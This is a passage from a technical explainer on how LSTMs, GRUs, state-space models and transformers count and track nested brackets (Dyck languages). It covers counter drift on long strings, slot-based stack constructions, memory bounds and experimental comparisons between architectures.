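| Bracket | `(` | `[` | `]` | `{` | `(` | `)` |
| Candidate | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Cell value | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Averaging head in a transformer | 1/1 | 2/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 3/5 | 2/6 |

The recurrent cell's value is not divided by the prefix length, so equal depths always give equal values. But each value depends on the one before it, so an error at position 5 carries over to position 6. The averaging head recomputes its value from the tokens at every position and does not inherit earlier errors, but the change each bracket makes to that value shrinks as the prefix grows.

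The cell's weak point is its gates, which are sigmoid functions that approach 1 but reach it only through rounding. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, the cell holds 39.5 after 50 open brackets instead of 50, because the contributions of earlier brackets have shrunk. If 50 close brackets follow, the cell falls below zero at the 34th, so the network would treat the stack as empty with 16 brackets still open.

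The rest of the network receives the cell's value only through the output o_t · tanh(c_t), where o_t is a third gate. This makes it easy to test whether the depth is zero but harder to tell large depths apart, since tanh(3) is 0.995 and tanh(4) is 0.999. A network can reduce the problem by counting in smaller steps.

### Why a GRU has trouble counting

The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a simpler relative of the LSTM. It uses one gate z_t to decide both how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new candidate to add:

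h_t = z_t · h_(t−1) + (1 − z_t) · g_t

The unit keeps its old value in full only when z_t is 1, but then it adds nothing. Its state is always an average of numbers between −1 and 1, so it can't leave that range.

With z_t fixed at 0.9 and candidates of +1 and −1, the string `((()))` produces the state values 0.10, 0.19, 0.27, 0.14, 0.03 and −0.07. The upward steps get smaller as the state rises, while the first step down is larger than any of them. Correcting for this would require a precise gate value for every depth, and Weiss and colleagues argue that such values are hard to find and keep stable. A GRU can learn to count up to some limit, but they don't expect it to count far beyond the depths in its training data.

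The same applies to a simple recurrent network with a tanh activation. With a ReLU activation, which has no upper limit, a simple network can count, but such networks are difficult to train.

### Counters in trained networks

Weiss and colleagues trained ten-unit LSTMs and GRUs to recognise two languages. The first, aⁿbⁿ, has n copies of a followed by n copies of b, like n open brackets followed by n close brackets. The second, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, needs two counters. The training strings went up to n = 100 for the first language and n = 50 for the second.

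The LSTM recognised aⁿbⁿ correctly up to n = 256. Beyond that, it rejected correct strings and accepted strings with one extra b. The GRU made this mistake from n = 39, well within its training range. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the LSTM was reliable up to n = 100, whereas the GRU accepted a string with 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's.

Weiss and colleagues looked for the counters by plotting the value of every cell as the network read a long string. Some of the LSTM's cells rose steadily during the a's and fell steadily during the b's. The GRU's plots showed no clear counters.

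These strings change direction only once or twice, while the depth of a Dyck string can rise and fall any number of times. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, tested this harder case. They trained small networks on strings of 2 to 50 brackets to predict the set of legal next brackets, and counted a string as correct only if every prediction was right. These are the median percentages of correct strings over ten runs, on strings of 52 to 100 brackets:

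| Language | Units | LSTM | GRU | Simple network with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 3 | 100 | 84.38 | 7.19 |
| Shuffle-2 | 4 | 99.35 | 93.12 | 2.75 |
| Shuffle-6 | 8 | 98.14 | 85.14 | 0.15 |
| Dyck-2 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

In an LSTM trained on Shuffle-6, where six bracket types balance independently, six of the eight cells rose and fell with the depths of the six types. In some networks, other units counted the length of the string.

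Like a successful probe, a plot that follows the depth shows only a correlation, and neither group changed a cell's value to see whether the predictions changed. But Suzgun and colleagues also found that an LSTM with a single unit can learn Dyck-1. This network can carry information forward only in its one cell, so its predictions must depend on that cell. The transformers in the probing experiments had dozens of numbers per position and could have stored depth in directions that the probes missed.

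### Drift on long strings

Suzgun and colleagues took their results as evidence of unbounded counting, but their longest test strings had 100 brackets. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, repeated the Dyck-1 experiment with single-unit networks and added 100 test strings of 1,000 brackets each. None of the ten LSTMs or ten GRUs got any of these strings entirely right. The only network that did was a ReLU network, which got 4% right.

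The first mistake came on average at position 917 in the LSTMs, 872 in the ReLU networks and 473 in the GRUs. To find out why, El-Naggar and colleagues used a string of 500 open brackets followed by 500 close brackets, and each type of network failed in its own way:

- Most LSTMs failed shortly before the end, so their count had reached zero too early. A forget gate slightly below 1 has this effect.
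- Most ReLU networks failed at the last bracket, because their steps down were slightly smaller than their steps up.
- The GRUs failed soon after the first close brackets, where the count was high and the steps down were too large.

The LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained had the opposite fault and needed an extra b to return to zero. They illustrate this with a cell that rises by 0.99 on each a and falls by 0.98 on each b, which leaves it half a step too high after 50 pairs.

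El-Naggar and colleagues found saturated gates in only a few LSTMs. Models with lower validation loss made their first mistake later in the sequence, but the loss fell more and more slowly as training continued, so they do not consider longer training a practical remedy.

El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023) later worked out exactly what a counter requires in the simplest case, in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*. Their network has one unit, which multiplies its old value by *U* and then adds *a* for an open bracket or *b* for a close bracket. The unit's value should end at zero if and only if the string has equally many open and close brackets, in any order. They prove that this works only if *U* = 1 and *b* = −*a*.

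A few short strings show why. The string `()` must give zero, so b = −U·a. Substituting this into the value for `(())` gives U·a·(U² − 1), which must also be zero. Neither U nor a can be zero, because a single bracket of either kind must give a nonzero value, so U is 1 or −1. If U were −1, the unbalanced string `((` would also give zero, so U must be 1.

Networks trained on strings of 2, 4 or 8 brackets came closer to these conditions as the training strings got longer, but did not meet them. This is probably because a small deviation hardly changes the output on short strings, so training has little error to correct.

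### Counting in state-space models

Interest in counters has revived with state-space models such as Mamba, recurrent networks whose new state is a linear function of the old one. This makes it possible to train them on all positions in parallel, like transformers. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, write the update as

h_t = A(x_t) · h_(t−1) + B(x_t)

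where x_t is the current input. With A = 1 and B = ±1, this is the LSTM counter again. They prove that state-space models can keep counters. They also prove that models like Mamba, in which A is never negative, can handle exactly the star-free languages among the regular ones. This includes every Dyck-(k,D) but excludes parity.

The linear update cannot correct drift in the counter. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) proves this limitation for any network whose update is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant. In a counter, reading `()` should leave the count unchanged, so the combined map for these two tokens must take 1 to 1 and 2 to 2. The only affine map from numbers to numbers that does this is the identity, so if the counter has drifted to 2.1, reading `()` leaves it at 2.1. A nonlinear map could keep 1 and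 2 fixed and still move 2.1 back towards 2.

Chung and colleagues tested networks on tasks other than bracket matching, including keeping a running total modulo 6. For this task, the training strings had up to 60 tokens and the test strings up to 1,000. A two-layer Mamba kept an accuracy of at least 90% only at length 60, a version that allows negative factors did so up to length 200, and a simple tanh network did so up to length 1,000.

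The tanh network did well because this total takes only six values, and a network can learn to settle on one of six points. Depth in Dyck-(k,D) also takes finitely many values, so a bounded state may be an advantage there, even though it prevents a network from counting without limit. An LSTM could also correct its errors by making its gates depend on the previous state, but in the counting solution the gates stay at 1, so the update is affine in the cell's value and small errors remain.

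### Why several bracket types need more than counters

A single counter is enough to recognize Dyck-1, but Dyck-2 also requires tracking the order of the open brackets, which one counter per bracket type doesn't record. Both counters are at 1 after `([` and after `[(`, but the only closing bracket that can come next is `]` for the first prefix and `)` for the second.

Adding more counters does not help if each can only increase, decrease, stay the same or reset to zero. After 30 open brackets of two types, the stack can have any of 2³⁰ contents, or about a billion. Three counters with values between −30 and 30 allow only about 227,000 combinations. The number of possible stacks grows exponentially with length, while the number of combinations grows only polynomially, so any fixed number of counters eventually has too few combinations to represent every stack. Weiss and colleagues make a related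 point about palindromes, which counter machines cannot recognise either. A row of open brackets followed by the matching close brackets is a palindrome with its second half relabelled.

This is consistent with the experiments by Suzgun and colleagues, in which the best LSTM got only 1.46% of the longer Dyck-2 strings right. But those LSTMs had only four units, while their training strings could in principle reach depth 25. Larger LSTMs might have done better on strings of limited depth.

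The same LSTM learned to predict the last bracket of a Dyck-2 string perfectly from all the others. One counter per bracket type is enough to solve this task without a stack, because only one bracket is open just before the end, and its type is the one whose counter is at 1. Suzgun and colleagues plotted the LSTM's cells and saw what looked like a complicated form of counting.

### A bounded stack in the cells

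If at most D brackets can be open at once, a network can keep the whole stack in D groups of cells, called slots. Hewitt and colleagues give weights that do this in a one-layer LSTM. The bottom of the stack is in slot 1, and the cells of an empty slot are all zero. The output gate hides every slot below the top, so the next step receives the position and contents of the top slot.

To push an open bracket:

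1. The candidate offers the code of the new bracket to all D slots.
2. The input gate is 1 only in the first empty slot, which comes directly after the visible top, so only this slot takes the code.
3. The forget gate is 1 everywhere, so the other slots keep their contents.

To pop a bracket when a close bracket arrives:

1. The input gate is 0 everywhere, so the network writes nothing.
2. The forget gate is 1 below the top slot and 0 from the top slot upwards, which erases the top bracket.
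3. The output gate opens one slot lower and exposes the new top.

For the running example with D = 3, the slots contain:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket read | `(` | `[` | `]` | `{` | `(` | `)` |
| Slot 3 | | | | | `(` | |
| Slot 2 | | `[` | | `{` | `{` | `{` |
| Slot 1 | `(` | `(` | `(` | `(` | `(` | `(` |
| Visible top | `(` | `[` | `(` | `{` | `(` | `{` |

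An open bracket is legal if slot D is empty, and the string may end if every slot is empty. The visible top determines which close bracket is legal. Popping erases a slot, so small errors from closed pairs do not build up as they do in a counter. The stored value of a bracket that stays open for a long time can still decay if the forget gate is slightly below 1.

The simplest code uses k cells per slot, one for each bracket type. Hewitt and colleagues reduce this to about log k with binary codes, but a binary code alone causes a problem. If the code is 01 for round brackets and 11 for curly ones, a stored 01 shares one 1 with each of them, so a linear map that counts shared 1s sees a tie. Storing the complement as well breaks the tie, because the map can then count all matching bits, as in the last step of the two-layer transformer. With a few extra cells that help to set the scores, the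 LSTM needs

3D⌈log k⌉ − D

units, with the logarithm in base 2. This is 15 for k = 3 and D = 3, and 80 for k = 8 and D = 10. Even with 100,000 bracket types, about the size of a vocabulary, a depth limit of 3 requires only 150 units. A simple recurrent network needs twice as many as the LSTM. It has no gates to choose between pushing and popping, so it computes both results in separate halves of its state and erases the wrong one.

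No recurrent network can use far fewer units than this construction. There are k^D different stacks of depth D, and the network must be in a different state for each, since otherwise it would close two different stacks with the same brackets. A network with d units of p bits each has at most 2^(dp) states, so d must be at least D log k / p. For a fixed p, this bound grows at the same rate as the number of units in the construction.

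The bound can still be far below what the construction uses. For k = 8 and D = 10, the bound requires 30 bits, which would fit into a single 32-bit number, while the construction spreads them over 80 units. The bound holds for any way of updating the state, including ones no ordinary network could carry out.

Sarrof and colleagues prove that state-space models can also reach this optimal memory without simulating a stack. In one possible design, the first layer counts the depth and the second layer has one slot for each depth. An open bracket at depth 2 overwrites slot 2, and close brackets erase nothing. After `([]{()`, the slots hold `(`, `{` and a leftover `(`, and because the depth is 2, the network reads the `{` in slot 2. Slot 2 always holds the latest open bracket at depth 2, which is the one the transformer finds by searching.

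### What each design costs

The table compares the LSTM's stack with the two-layer transformer that matches depths, for a string of n tokens:

| | LSTM with D slots | Two-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per vector | order of D log k | order of log k |
| Vectors kept for the next prediction | one state | one per earlier position |
| Bits per number | fixed | order of log n |
| Layers | 1 | 2 |
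| Running time | proportional to n | proportional to n² |
| Known string | one token after another | all positions at once |

Yao and colleagues call the first row a memory advantage for transformers, but note that it requires more precision and running time. The lower bound doesn't apply to the transformer because it doesn't have to compress the prefix into one vector. It keeps all the earlier brackets and looks up the one it needs. For k = 8, each vector after the first layer needs about eight numbers: four for the bracket type, one for openness, one for the position and two for the depth. After 700 tokens, the transformer stores 5,600 numbers, compared with 80 cells in the LSTM.

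The saving also depends on the transformer being able to choose where to attend. The counting program by Altabaa and colleagues, which uses only uniform averages, needs on the order of kD numbers per position, more than the LSTM needs.

The comparison in the first row also depends on precision. Only the transformer's position and depth numbers have to be precise, so each position needs roughly log k + log n bits, compared with D log k for a recurrent state. The transformer's vector is smaller when there are many bracket types and deep nesting. But for k = 2 and D = 3, the recurrent network's stack takes about 3 bits, while numbering 1,000 positions in the transformer takes 10.

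A recurrent network can also exchange memory for precision by keeping a whole stack in the digits of a single number, which it divides to push and multiplies to pop, as Hewitt and colleagues explain. Each bracket takes up some of the digits, and Weiss and colleagues estimate that a 32-bit number has room for roughly 15 items in one such scheme. In *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, Korsky and Berwick (2019) prove that simple recurrent networks with fixed precision recognise exactly the regular languages, which include Dyck-(k,D) but not Dyck-1.

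This seems to contradict the claim that an LSTM with finite precision can count without limit, but the two results define finite precision differently. According to Sarrof and colleagues, Weiss's group limits the digits after the point but allows whole numbers of any size. A counter that goes up to n needs about log n bits, and the recurrent construction in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) uses the same precision. For Dyck-1, both kinds of network need precision that grows with log n. In practice this is a minor limit, since a 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly. The trained counters failed much earlier because of their weights.

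Fixed memory also matters for tasks other than bracket matching. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that some linear recurrent networks can track states that transformers cannot, but that their fixed memory limits them on tasks that require recalling a lot of earlier text.

### The direct comparison

To test the memory advantage, Yao and colleagues trained one-layer LSTMs on their Dyck-(8,10) strings and compared them with two-layer transformers that used the single-number position code. The vectors had 10 to 100 numbers. A close bracket counted as correct only if the model gave the correct type more than 80% of the probability it assigned to all close brackets.

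On strings of the training length, the transformer did better than the LSTM throughout. On strings of 701 to 1,400 tokens, these were the smallest widths that reached each level of accuracy:

| Accuracy on close brackets | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| above 90% | 20 | 40 |
| above 95% | 30 | 50 |

The size of the advantage depends on what one counts. Across its two layers, the transformer uses 40 and 60 numbers per position, about as many as the LSTM's 40 and 50 cells. But an LSTM also passes on its gated output, which doubles its figures to 80 and 100. These totals exclude the vectors from earlier positions that the transformer has to keep.

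The LSTM needed fewer units than the 80 in Hewitt and colleagues' construction. This is consistent with the lower bound, which allows much smaller networks. A network can also score above 95% while still failing on some of the deepest stacks.

In Yao and colleagues' test of 16 languages, where the transformer stayed above 94% on longer strings, both networks used vectors of at most 50 numbers. The LSTM fell below 80% on three languages, Dyck-(32,15), Dyck-(128,10) and Dyck-(128,15). By Hewitt and colleagues' formula, an LSTM would need 210, 200 and 300 units for these, more than for any of the other 13. The LSTM also fell below 80% on strings of the training length, so unfamiliar lengths cannot be the main reason for its low scores.

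With more units and more data, LSTMs do much better. Hewitt and colleagues set the number of units by their formula and trained LSTMs on up to 20 million tokens, ten times as many as Yao and colleagues used. For 2 to 128 bracket types and maximum depths of 3 and 5, the error on close brackets in longer strings fell below 0.01%. For the larger languages, the training strings contained only a small fraction of the possible stacks, so the networks cannot have memorised each stack separately and must have learned something that carries over from one stack to another, as a code with separate slots would. But the test measured only predictions, so it doesn't show whether the trained LSTMs use slots.
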